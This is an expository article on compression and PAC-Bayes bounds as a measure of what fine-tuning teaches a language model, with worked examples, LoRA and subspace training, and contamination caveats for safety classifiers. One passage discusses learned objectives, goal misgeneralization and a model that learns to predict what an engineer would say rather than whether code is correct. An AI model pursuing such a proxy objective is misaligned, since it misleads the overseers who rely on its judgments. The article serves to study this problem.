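# Compression bounds as a measure of how much fine-tuning teaches a language model

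## Fine-tuning as a message sent to a pretrained model

A compression bound is a theorem from statistical learning theory that limits how often a trained model will err on new data. It uses the model's error rate on its training data and the number of bits needed to write the model down. The guarantee is strong when the model takes few bits and makes few errors on a large training set. Researchers developed these bounds mostly on image classifiers and later applied them to language models. Most of what a fine-tuned language model contains was there before fine-tuning, so it is enough to write down the change. The size of that change in bits can also be interpreted, more loosely, as a measure of how much fine-tuning taught the model, and perhaps of what it taught.

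A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as worked solutions to math problems or labeled emails. Sometimes the data contain answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well.

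Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, but developers often freeze the pretrained weights and train a small set of additional numbers that modify their effect. The frozen pretrained model is called the base model, and the learned change, stored separately, is called the adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used kind of adapter, expresses the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries. An adapter does nothing without the base model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) describes how people publish adapters on model hubs, exchange them with others who have the same base model, and load them when needed.

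### Sender and receiver

Fine-tuning can be described as a message between a sender and a receiver who each have a copy of the same base model. The sender also has the fine-tuning data, trains on them, and wants the receiver to have the fine-tuned model. Sending billions of weights would be wasteful, since the receiver already has nearly all the information. The sender therefore transmits only the adapter, in coded form, and the receiver decodes it with a decoder both agreed on beforehand and attaches it to the base model. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) treats training as the encoder, the adapter as a message of finite length, and the frozen model as side information, which is the information-theory term for what the receiver already knows.

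The message doesn't need to include anything the sender and receiver agreed on before anyone looked at the fine-tuning data. This includes the base model's weights, the decoder program, the file format, and any random numbers that both can regenerate from a shared seed. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) use the term "helper string" for any such information fixed before seeing the training sample. Their simplest example is the network's random initial weights. If both parties have these, only the difference between the final and initial weights needs to be compressed. In fine-tuning, the base model's weights replace the random ones as the starting point.

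The message must contain anything the sender chose based on the data, including settings such as how many numbers to train or how coarsely to round them. This rule is easy to break with language models because their pretraining text comes from so many sources. If the developer pretrained the base model on the same examples later used for fine-tuning, including their labels, the base model already gives the receiver some of the data, and the bit count is too low.

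The length of the message depends on the model that receives it. A base model that can already nearly do the task needs only a short correction, while a network with random weights would need a message that encodes the entire skill.

### The vocabulary, with one example

Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model to sort incoming emails into "complaint" and "other", using 40,000 emails that its staff have labeled.

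A hypothesis is one fully specified model that training could return, here the base model plus one coded adapter. If the company ends up with a particular 300-byte file, the base model plus that file is a hypothesis, and flipping a bit in the file gives a different, possibly useless, hypothesis.

The training error is the average loss on the sample. The loss is a penalty for each example, here one for a wrong label and zero for a right one, so a model that mislabels 1,200 of the 40,000 emails has a training error of 3 percent. The expected error is the average loss on new draws from the same distribution, here the share of mistakes the model would make on an endless supply of new emails from the same source. One cannot observe the expected error directly, but one can estimate it on emails held back from training, or bound it. A model has overfitted when its expected error is much higher than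 its training error.

The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the code that a fixed decoder uses to rebuild it. The 300-byte file has a description length of 2,400 bits, no matter how many weights the base model has.

For the counting to work, the codes have to form a prefix code, a set of codewords none of which begins another. The set 0, 10, 11 qualifies. Adding the codeword 1 would break the rule, since a receiver who had just read a 1 could not tell whether the message was over. This requirement makes short codewords scarce, because using one rules out every longer codeword that begins with it. Code lengths can therefore double as a prior, meaning a set of weights over hypotheses that is fixed before seeing the training sample and sums to at most one. Each additional bit halves a hypothesis's weight. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Non-Vacuous Generalization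 Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* that choosing a compression scheme amounts to declaring which models one finds plausible, because a good scheme gives its short codes to the likely ones.

A bound is vacuous when it guarantees nothing better than a trivial predictor would achieve, usually random guessing. A guarantee that the email sorter will be wrong at most half the time is vacuous, since flipping a coin would do as well. The sorter may still be excellent, but the proof hasn't shown it. For a long time, bounds for large neural networks were usually vacuous.

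### Why a short description seldom fits by luck

If 100 emails were labeled by coin flips, there would be nothing to learn, and a rule written down beforehand would match all the labels with probability 1 in 2^100. But training searches through many rules, and each one is another chance to match by luck. Code length limits how many rules there can be. A prefix code has room for at most 1,024 rules of ten bits or fewer, so the chance that any of them matches is still below one in a billion billion billion. At a hundred bits, there is room for a separate rule for every possible labeling, for example by listing the labels at one bit per email, so a perfect match is no evidence that there was anything to learn.

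Real labels are not coin flips, so the risk is milder: an adapter that would misclassify a fifth of all future emails might, by chance, misclassify almost none of the training emails. The same reasoning applies, because each bad adapter has only a small chance of doing this well on a large sample. If few adapters have short codes, probably none of them did so by chance. The strength of this argument depends on the number of bits in the code relative to the number of examples, and the derivation of the bound gives the exact relationship.

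The argument has three limits. The sender and receiver must fix the code before training, since anyone who designs a code afterward can give the winning adapter the codeword 0. The argument also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, and its conclusion covers only new draws from that source, so the company learns nothing about emails in another language or from another industry. Finally, although a short code that fits much data implies low expected error, a long code does not imply high expected error, and plenty of models that nobody knows how to compress work well.

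### How the method developed

The principle is much older than deep learning. Zhou and colleagues trace it to Rissanen's work on minimum description length in the 1980s and to a 1993 paper in which Hinton and van Camp applied it to very small networks. Modern networks seemed to violate it because they have far more weights than training examples. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks by moving only within a small, randomly oriented subspace of the weights, so they could store the result as two random seeds and a short list of numbers. In the same year, Arora and colleagues set out a general framework for bounding a network's error using a compressed version of it, and Zhou and colleagues applied a PAC-Bayes bound, which measures a trained model against a prior fixed in advance, to networks compressed with existing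 methods. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used random subspaces to fine-tune pretrained models and interpreted the number of trained coordinates as the description length of a task within the framework that the pretrained model provides. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, tightened the bounds for image classifiers by rounding the subspace coordinates to a few learned values and giving the more common values shorter codes. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, extended this work to language models by combining LoRA with a random subspace, and applied the result to pretraining. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement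 Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended it to reinforcement learning on models with billions of weights.

*Position* (2025), a critique of generalization measures in deep learning, objects to the word "explain" in the 2022 title, arguing that a tight bound need not identify the cause of good generalization. Ordinary networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. If the compressed version used in the bound fits that data much less well, the bound arguably reflects the quality of the compression scheme more than whatever makes the original network generalize. Arora and colleagues had already noted that their guarantee covers the compressed network, not the original. The objection does not dispute the theorems. For fine-tuning, it is a reason to treat the coded adapter as the hypothesis, since that is the model the receiver will run, and to be cautious about drawing conclusions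 about anything else from the bit count.

### What the bits might be counting

The bits could literally hold training data. An adapter could store the labels of particular emails, or whole passages from them, and anyone who received the file might then recover information the company never meant to publish. Tan and colleagues measure this kind of content directly by training adapters on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no pattern to learn, so if an adapter reduces the number of bits needed to encode one, it must have stored information about that sequence during training.

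The bits might instead specify behavior on the training distribution, such as how to make this base model sort emails of this kind correctly, whichever examples were in the sample. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure this as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance on a task when given access to the pretrained weights. The program may contain an adapter, a prompt or a few compressed training examples. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but any program that reaches the chosen performance gives an upper bound on it. David and colleagues' behavioral rate applies to an adapter that has already been trained. It is the smallest stored size at which the adapter, once compressed and reloaded, keeps a set share of its fine-tuning gain.

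The most ambitious hope is that the bits reveal something about the learned objective, meaning what the model's behavior is directed at, including on inputs unlike its training data. This is the question that makes the subject interesting for AI safety. It arises because, as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) explains, training selects models by their performance on the training data and does not directly control the objective that produced that performance. Several objectives can produce the same performance. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model might be predicting whether the code is correct or predicting what the engineer would say. The two predictions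 differ only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to catch, and the example assumes that the training set contained no such code. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an older case, in which a video game agent that had always found the coin at the end of the level kept running to the end after the experimenters moved the coin.

If the training data cannot determine which objective a model acquires, a bias in training toward simple solutions may do so. *Risks from Learned Optimization* illustrates this with a maze. Listing every turn through one long maze takes a long description, whereas a general method for finding paths through mazes is fairly short. A training procedure that favored short descriptions might therefore produce a solver for all mazes after training on a single one. Similarly, if one objective takes fewer bits to describe than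 its rivals, training might be more likely to produce it, and counting bits would be a way to predict this beforehand. Such a prediction would be useful because nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out.

An earlier post, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observes that arguments about simplicity have usually concerned the simplicity of a goal by itself, not that of the whole configuration of weights involved in pursuing it. An adapter file, however, encodes a change to weights. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" are both short sentences in English, but the amount of information needed to correct a given base model to do either depends on what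 that model can already compute about code and about engineers.

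## How a number of bits becomes a bound on error

Replacing perfect matches with error rates turns the argument about coin-flip labels into a theorem. R(h) is the expected error of a hypothesis h, R̂(h) is its training error, and m is the number of training examples. We assume that the loss on any example lies in an interval of width Δ. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right label has a loss of 0, Δ is 1. Logarithms below are natural unless marked with another base.

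### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

Suppose the company with the email sorter had written down one particular adapter before collecting any emails. The adapter's training error would then be an average of 40,000 independent numbers, each with mean R(h), and such an average rarely lands far from its mean. Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on how often it does:

Pr[ R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t ] ≤ exp(−2mt²/Δ²)

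The left side is the probability, over the draw of the sample, that the training error understates the expected error by t or more. Now pick a failure probability δ that one can live with, set the right side equal to it, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√( log(1/δ) / 2m )

For 40,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.6 percentage points. An ordinary test on held-out emails uses this calculation, with the model fixed before the test emails arrive.

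The inequality doesn't apply to the training emails. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) points out that it covers a hypothesis fixed beforehand, whereas the hypothesis that training returns depends on the data. The proof requires the losses of h on the 40,000 emails to be independent of one another, and they no longer are once h depends on the whole sample.

### Dividing up the chance of failure

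We can avoid this problem by proving the inequality for all hypotheses at once, so that it also holds for whichever one training returns. Each hypothesis has its own bad event, in which the sample makes it look better than it is by more than its margin t. By the union bound, the probability that at least one bad event happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With M hypotheses, we can allow each bad event a probability of δ/M, which changes log(1/δ) in the formula to log(M/δ). Alquier attributes the extra log M to having to learn which of M predictors is best.

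Equal shares are a poor choice when some hypotheses are much likelier than others to come out of training. Lotfi and colleagues, in their proof for language models, instead give each hypothesis a share of δ in proportion to its prior weight P(h). They choose the margin t(h) so that

exp(−2m t(h)²/Δ²) = P(h)δ

The weights sum to at most one, so the failure probabilities sum to at most δ. Solving for t(h) gives the finite-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

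R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m )

The second term on the right is the complexity penalty. A hypothesis with little prior weight gets a small share of the allowed failure probability, so the bound on its error needs a wide margin.

The proof does not require the prior to be correct. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, contrasts this with Bayesian inference, where the prior is part of a joint model of rules and data. Here the prior expresses only the learner's preference among rules, and the proof assumes no relationship between it and the distribution of the data. A bad prior makes the bound loose but does not invalidate it.

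### From code lengths to prior weights

The weights come from a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A hypothesis whose codeword is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). These weights sum to at most one, a result known as Kraft's inequality. To see why, we can flip a fair coin repeatedly and write the results as zeros and ones. The sequence begins with a given codeword of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). It can begin with at most one codeword, so these probabilities sum to at most one. For example, the code 0, 10, 11 has weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter, which sum to one, so no fourth codeword can be added.

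With this prior, log 1/P(h) is the code length in bits times log 2, so each bit adds about 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

Which code should one use? Compression bounds usually start from an ideal one, the Solomonoff prior. It weights each hypothesis by 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the prefix Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language whose programs form a prefix code, that outputs h. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, divide these weights by their sum Z, which Kraft's inequality keeps at or below one. Dividing by such a number can only raise a weight, so P(h) is at least 2^(−K(h)), and log 1/P(h) is at most K(h) log 2. (Lotfi and colleagues write the prior as at most 2^(−K(h)), but the argument needs the inequality in the other direction.)

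No algorithm can compute K(h) in general. The bound only needs an upper limit on it, though, and any actual file that the decoder can turn back into h provides one, because the shortest program is no longer than that file plus whatever marks its end. If the file has C(h) bits, then

log 1/P(h) ≤ C(h) log 2 + 2 log C(h)

The last term counts the extra bits needed to show where a string of C bits ends. The sender first transmits the string's length, which takes about log₂ C bits in binary, and showing where the length itself ends takes about as many again. Lamb and colleagues shorten this slightly by using the Elias delta code, which adds 11 bits to an 80-bit file. The Elias gamma code, which earlier work on language models used, adds 13. An inefficient compressor still gives a valid bound, but a looser one.

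### What the budget buys

The email sorter had a 300-byte file, or 2,400 bits, and a training error of 3 percent on 40,000 emails. The file contributes 2,400 × 0.693 + 2 log 2,400, or about 1,679 nats, to the penalty. Adding 3 for δ = 0.05, dividing by 80,000 and taking the square root gives 0.145. The company can be 95 percent confident that the sorter will mislabel at most 17.5 percent of new emails from the same source. This bound is far weaker than one from a held-back test set, but well below the 50 percent error rate of guessing by coin flip. The company also got it while using every labeled email for training.

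One can also start with an acceptable penalty and calculate the longest file that achieves it. For 500,000 examples and a penalty of 0.1, the numerator under the square root can be at most 2 × 500,000 × 0.1² = 10,000 nats, or 14,427 bits. The confidence level uses about 4 of these bits and the end marker about 28, which leaves roughly 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, for the adapter.

The budget grows in proportion to the number of examples. At a penalty of 0.1, every 35 additional examples add about one bit. The budget also grows with the square of the penalty, so for a penalty of 0.05 the adapter has to fit into about 450 bytes. Lowering the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million reduces the budget by only about 16 bits.

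These budgets are far smaller than the number of bits an ordinary adapter takes. McAllester considers the simplest code, which writes each of d parameters with b bits, for a total of bd bits. An adapter with a million parameters at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits, and reducing its penalty to 0.1 would require about 550 million examples. Storing the parameters more compactly helps, but most of the reduction has to come from training far fewer of them.

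### The general form, with a distribution over hypotheses

The finite-hypothesis bound is a special case of a larger family. A PAC-Bayes bound covers a distribution Q over hypotheses, called the posterior, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. To make a prediction, one draws a hypothesis from Q and uses it. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Alquier presents these bounds as a generalization of the union bound that also works for infinitely many hypotheses. In place of log M stands the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, which for a countable set of hypotheses is

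KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) log( Q(h)/P(h) )

This is zero when Q equals P, and large when Q concentrates on hypotheses to which the prior gave little weight. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard version, in the form given by Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log((2 + √(2m))/δ)) / 2m )

where R(Q) and R̂(Q) are averages over hypotheses drawn from Q.

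If Q is a point mass, with all its weight on a single adapter h, every term of the sum vanishes except the one for h. Since Q(h) = 1, the divergence is log 1/P(h), which is the code length of h. The resulting bound differs from the finite-hypothesis bound only by the factor 2 + √(2m) inside the logarithm, which adds about 5 bits at 792 examples and 10 bits at 500,000.

Spreading the posterior out can lower the penalty. If 1,024 adapters have equal prior weight and perform equally well, a posterior spread evenly over them has a divergence 10 bits smaller than a point mass on any one of them, because the sender no longer has to specify which one to use. Spreading also removes some of the looseness in the union bound, which treats the bad events as if they never overlapped, even though nearly identical adapters tend to have misleadingly low error on the same samples.

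Work on compressed language models has mostly given up this saving. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that a spread-out posterior might give tighter guarantees, but they use point masses because someone who deploys a single adapter wants a guarantee for that adapter. With a spread-out posterior, estimating the error requires running many sampled models, and the guarantee would cover their average error.

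### A tighter bound when training error is low

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so for a zero-or-one loss its margin is wider than necessary when errors are rare. Over the same number of flips, the average varies much less for a coin that comes up heads one time in a hundred than for a fair coin, but Hoeffding's inequality gives both the same margin, which has to be wide enough for the fair coin.

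The waste is easiest to see when the training error is zero. A hypothesis with expected error p gets all m examples right with probability (1 − p)^m. Give this event the usual share of the failure budget, P(h)δ, and solve for p. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis with no training errors satisfies

R(h) ≤ 1 − exp( −(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / m )

When the fraction in the exponent is small, the right side is close to the fraction itself, so the penalty is roughly the number of nats per example. The Hoeffding penalty is the square root of half that number, which is much larger when the number is small. At 0.01 nats per example, the first penalty is about 0.01 and the Hoeffding penalty is about 0.07.

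For training errors above zero, McAllester's proof shows the same effect. It starts from a sharper inequality, the relative Chernoff bound, in which the margin is proportional to the square root of R(h), so that the margin narrows as the expected error falls. The resulting bound is convenient but has a factor of 2 left over when the training error is zero. Lamb and colleagues use a version that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derived by strengthening a bound of Olivier Catoni's. For a point mass on h, it is

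R(h) ≤ min over λ > 0 of [ 1 − exp( −(λR̂(h) + log 1/P(h) + log((2 + √(2m))/δ)) / m ) ] / (1 − exp(−λ/m))

The number λ sets how heavily training errors count relative to bits. Catoni's original bound required choosing λ before seeing the data. The newer version holds for every λ at once, so one can try different values to make the right side as small as possible. When the training error is zero, the best choice is to let λ grow without limit, which gives the expression derived in the previous paragraphs, apart from the factor 2 + √(2m). Strictly, "min" means the greatest lower bound, since the right side may approach that value without reaching it at any λ.

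Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove that this bound equals an older one by Seeger and Langford, which is easier to interpret. The older bound is the largest expected error p under which the observed training error q would not be too surprising. The surprise, q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), can be at most the total number of nats divided by m.

One of the base models used by Lamb and colleagues is a safety classifier with 32 layers. They describe an adapter for it that stores its weights and a scale factor in 80 bits (the section on coding explains how). With the 11-bit end marker, the code takes 91 bits, or 63.1 nats. Suppose such an adapter made no errors on their smallest training set, which has 792 examples. At δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding version bounds its error rate on new examples by √((63.1 + 3.0)/1,584) = 0.204. The Catoni-style version gives a tighter bound of 1 − exp(−(63.1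 + 6.7)/792) = 0.084.

This advantage shrinks quickly as the training error rises. Keeping the 91 bits and 792 examples and changing only the training error gives:

| Training error | Hoeffding guarantee | Catoni-style guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.4% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 25.4% | 19.4% |
| 15% | 35.4% | 33.5% |
| 30% | 50.4% | 50.7% |

Once training error reaches 30 percent, the extra factor in the logarithm cancels the gain. Consistent with this, Lamb and colleagues found that Hoeffding-type bounds were only about 0.015 looser on average for their actual safety classifiers, which do make training errors. For the email sorter, which has a 3 percent training error, switching to the Catoni-style bound lowers the guarantee from 17.5 to 10.7 percent.

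The Catoni-style bound also gives a sensible result for an adapter that only lists the label of every training email. Such an adapter uses one bit per email and makes no training errors, so the formula bounds its error rate at 1 − ½, plus a little for the end marker and the confidence level, which is no better than the error rate of a coin flip.

### How the assumptions fail

The examples must be independent draws from the distribution the guarantee covers. Suppose the company's 40,000 emails came from 4,000 threads of ten messages each. Messages in a thread resemble one another, so a model that labels one correctly by luck will often label the other nine correctly too. The company could treat each thread as one example, with the share of mislabeled messages as its loss, but m would fall to 4,000 and the Hoeffding guarantee would rise from 17.5 to 49 percent. Words in a text also depend on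 one another. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of the guarantee for dependent tokens, which the section on next-word prediction explains.

The examples can be strange or hostile, as long as they are drawn independently. A guarantee can cover deliberate attempts to fool a classifier if the training sample and later inputs contain such attempts in the same proportions. The guarantee no longer holds if the source of the examples changes. For example, the safety classifiers of Lamb and colleagues judge another model's answers, so the guarantee must be recalculated when that model gets a new system prompt.

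The loss must also have a known upper limit. The zero-or-one loss has one, but the usual loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right token, does not. A single confident mistake can make this loss arbitrarily large, and a sample that happens to contain no such mistake does not reveal this risk. McAllester caps the loss at a chosen maximum, while work on next-word prediction alters the model's probabilities instead.

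For fine-tuned models, the hardest assumption to check is that the prior and the decoder are independent of the sample. The base model is part of the decoder. If its developer pretrained it on the examples used to compute the bound, the hypothesis "base model with an empty adapter" was not fixed before the data were seen, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it. If a base model had memorized all 792 labels, for example, a one-bit adapter would leave the training error at zero, and the Catoni-style formula would return about 1 percent, whatever the model's real error on new examples. Lamb and colleagues emphasize that the base model need not be independent of the distribution the sample came from, so it can have learned any amount about the general subject. This prior knowledge is what allows the adapter to be short.

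Lamb and colleagues write that their four datasets are standard evaluation sets and that they know of no use of them in training the base models. Some overlap is still possible. For the two largest datasets, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, they compute the bound on the portion published for training, and developers of safety classifiers do train on such data. *GSPR* (2025), which describes a different safety classifier, lists 6,000 examples from the same BeaverTails portion among its training data. Three of the five base models belong to the Qwen3Guard family, whose training data Qwen (2025) describes as more than 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic samples. That description is compatible with overlap but doesn't establish it.

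There is also indirect evidence of contamination for the largest of these models, Qwen3Guard-8B. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that it scored 91.0 percent on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8 percent on 145 newly written ones, and suggests contamination as a possible cause. But the new prompts hid their purpose behind professional framing and were probably harder, which could explain the drop without any contamination. The result also doesn't show that the four datasets used for the bounds were affected. The guarantees for these models are best read as conditional on no overlap between those datasets and the base model's training data. Labeling new examples after the base model's release would remove this condition.

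### Choices made after seeing the data

A developer rarely trains just one adapter. Suppose the company tries eight combinations of adapter size and rounding precision and keeps the one with the best bound. The message must then include three bits to identify that combination. In general, identifying one of K configurations takes log₂ K bits, rounded up. The union bound gives the same answer, because splitting δ equally among K separate bounds adds log K nats to each.

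Encoding these selections takes few bits, but leaving those bits out invalidates the guarantee. Lamb and colleagues add at most 5 bits for their selections. In the 80-bit example with no training errors, 5 more bits would raise the error bound from 8.4 to 8.8 percent, and even a search over a thousand configurations would add only 10 bits. Lotfi and colleagues also include the bits for their hyperparameter search in the message length. Similarly, a prompt must be encoded if it was chosen for its performance on the training sample, but not if it was written beforehand.

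The developer can make some choices after looking at the data without adding bits to the message. The receiver can rebuild the model without knowing the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or when training stopped, so the message doesn't include them. The bound holds for all hypotheses simultaneously, so it applies to the trained model however the developer arrived at it.

The bound covers the model that the decoder rebuilds, so R̂(h) must be that model's training error. If rounding the adapter to 80 bits raises the training error from 10 to 14 percent, the bound must use 14 percent. The unrounded adapter may well be better, but it is a different hypothesis with a longer code, so the bound computed from the 80-bit code doesn't apply to it. A company that wanted to deploy the unrounded version could run both models on fresh unlabeled emails and measure how often they disagree,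 because their error rates can differ by at most their rate of disagreement. It would have to add that rate to the bound, plus a margin for the uncertainty in estimating it, so deploying the rounded model is simpler.

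## Training in a random or low-rank subspace

With half a million examples and a penalty of 0.1, an adapter has to fit into about 1.8 kilobytes. That is room for 450 numbers at 32 bits each, while LoRA adapters for large language models usually contain millions. Subspace training reduces the count by adjusting only a few coordinates, which a fixed map turns into a change to all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + Pw

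Here θ₀ is the list of the base model's D weights, w is a list of d trained coordinates, and P is a fixed D × d matrix. Each column of P is a direction in the space of all weights, and the matching coordinate sets how far to move along it. Training starts at w = 0, which is the base model, and adjusts w by ordinary gradient descent.

The columns of P are usually random. A few hundred random directions can lead to a good model because good models are plentiful. Li and colleagues, who introduced the method, illustrate this with the toy problem of finding 1,000 numbers such that the first hundred sum to 1, the next hundred sum to 2, and so on up to 10. There are only ten conditions, so the solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions. A random ten-dimensional flat slice almost surely meets that set, while a nine-dimensional one almost surely misses it. In the same way, a random line in three-dimensional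 space almost surely meets a given plane, while a random point almost surely misses it.

Nobody can count the conditions for a neural network this way, so Li and colleagues raised d step by step until the trained network performed well enough. The smallest such d is the intrinsic dimension. They set the threshold at 90 percent of the performance of ordinary training because the measured dimension varied widely at a threshold of 100 percent.

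On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights reached the threshold with about 750 coordinates. Across twenty networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. The intrinsic dimension rose sharply when there was more to learn. Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of all 50,000 training images, so that a network could only memorize them, and a network that had needed about 750 coordinates for the true labels then needed 190,000.

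### Describing and computing the map

P has D × d entries, but the message doesn't need to include them because the sender and receiver can both rebuild P from a shared seed. Trying several seeds and keeping the best would add a few bits to the message and gain little, since Li and colleagues found that solution quality varied little between random draws of P.

Computing with P is harder than describing it. For RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, Aghajanyan and colleagues calculate that an ordinary random matrix with 1,000 columns would fill 1.42 terabytes of memory. They used the Fastfood transform, which multiplies by a random matrix without storing it. The transform flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, mixes all the coordinates using a Hadamard matrix (a matrix of plus and minus ones that a fast algorithm can apply without storing), shuffles them, multiplies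 each by a random number, and mixes again. Repeating this with new random numbers produces as many outputs as the model has weights. The memory needed grows with D instead of D × d. Li and colleagues timed one pass through the map and back for 60 million weights and 600,000 coordinates. It took 0.8 seconds with Fastfood, and they extrapolated that it would take over an hour with an ordinary matrix.

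Another way to build P is to take the Kronecker product of two much smaller random matrices, Q₁ and Q₂, each with √D rows and √d columns. To apply P, one arranges the coordinates w in a square matrix, multiplies it by Q₁ on the left and the transpose of Q₂ on the right, and flattens the result into the list of weight changes. With 100 million weights and 10,000 coordinates, Q₁ and Q₂ have a million entries each, whereas P written out in full would have a trillion. For image classifiers, Lotfi and colleagues found that Kronecker products performed almost identically to ordinary random matrices and ran much faster than Fastfood.

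### How many coordinates fine-tuning needs

Li and colleagues started from random weights, whereas Aghajanyan and colleagues measured how many coordinates it takes to fine-tune a pretrained language model. Their main experiments used two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, standard models in 2020, and two tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training pairs, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it decides whether two questions are equivalent. For each model and task, they ran 100 subspace trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, and tried four learning rates for each. The coordinates also had to generate the classification head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal state into a yes or no, so d counts everything the model learned during fine-tuning.

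They kept the 90 percent criterion, so if full fine-tuning reaches 85 percent accuracy, training in the subspace has to reach 76.5 percent. This is more lenient than it may sound, because guessing already scores 50 percent on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers. On such a task, a model at the threshold in this example has lost about a quarter of the gain over guessing.

They also tested a variant that takes the network's layers into account. The plain method scatters the change over all layers alike, although some layers may matter more for a given task. The layer-aware version multiplies the change in each layer i by a trained scale factor λᵢ:

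θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pw)ᵢ

The scale factors count toward d, so a model with 24 layers would have 24 fewer coordinates left for w. This trade lowered the intrinsic dimension in seven of eight cases and left it unchanged in the other:

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer-aware | QQP, plain | QQP, layer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
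| RoBERTa-base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The best-known result is the 207 coordinates for RoBERTa-large on MRPC, fewer than one for every million weights. To investigate the cause of such low numbers, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily during pretraining, although the model had not yet seen the tasks. Throughout pretraining, easier tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews, needed fewer coordinates than a logical inference task designed to be hard for models.

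Larger models also tended to need fewer coordinates. The evidence for this trend is weaker because Aghajanyan and colleagues compared published models from eight families, which differ in training data and method as well as in size. Training one kind of model at many sizes would have cost too much. Still, the larger models needed fewer coordinates even though a better model has a higher threshold to reach.

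All these figures are upper limits that depend on how the search was done. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that a subspace may contain a solution that a particular optimizer or learning rate fails to find. In its experiments, networks that kept only their largest weights and were trained further often reached low loss with fewer numbers than random subspaces needed. But a description of such a network must also record which weights remain, and identifying one weight among 355 million takes 28 bits, so using fewer numbers doesn't make the description shorter.

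### A dimension is not yet a number of bits

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the minimal description length of a task, given the pretrained model. The receiver can turn RoBERTa-large into a paraphrase detector with 207 coordinates, which take up 828 bytes at 32 bits each. On this interpretation, pretraining builds a compression scheme for language tasks in general, and tasks have shorter descriptions when the base model is better.

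The dimension of the subspace can be converted to a number of bits only once the precision of each coordinate is fixed. A coordinate is a real number, and a single real number with unlimited digits could in principle encode the entire training set. Li and colleagues noted in their original study that the degrees of freedom they counted are proportional to bits only if every coordinate has the same precision.

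The omission matters in the bound that Aghajanyan and colleagues derive. They show that, with high probability, the expected error exceeds the training error by at most a term of order √(d/m), where m is the number of examples. Their proof starts from a result of Arora and colleagues in which the term is √(d log r/m), with r the number of values each coordinate can take. They treat log r as a constant and drop it, which is legitimate for a statement about growth rates, but the constant can determine whether a guarantee is vacuous.

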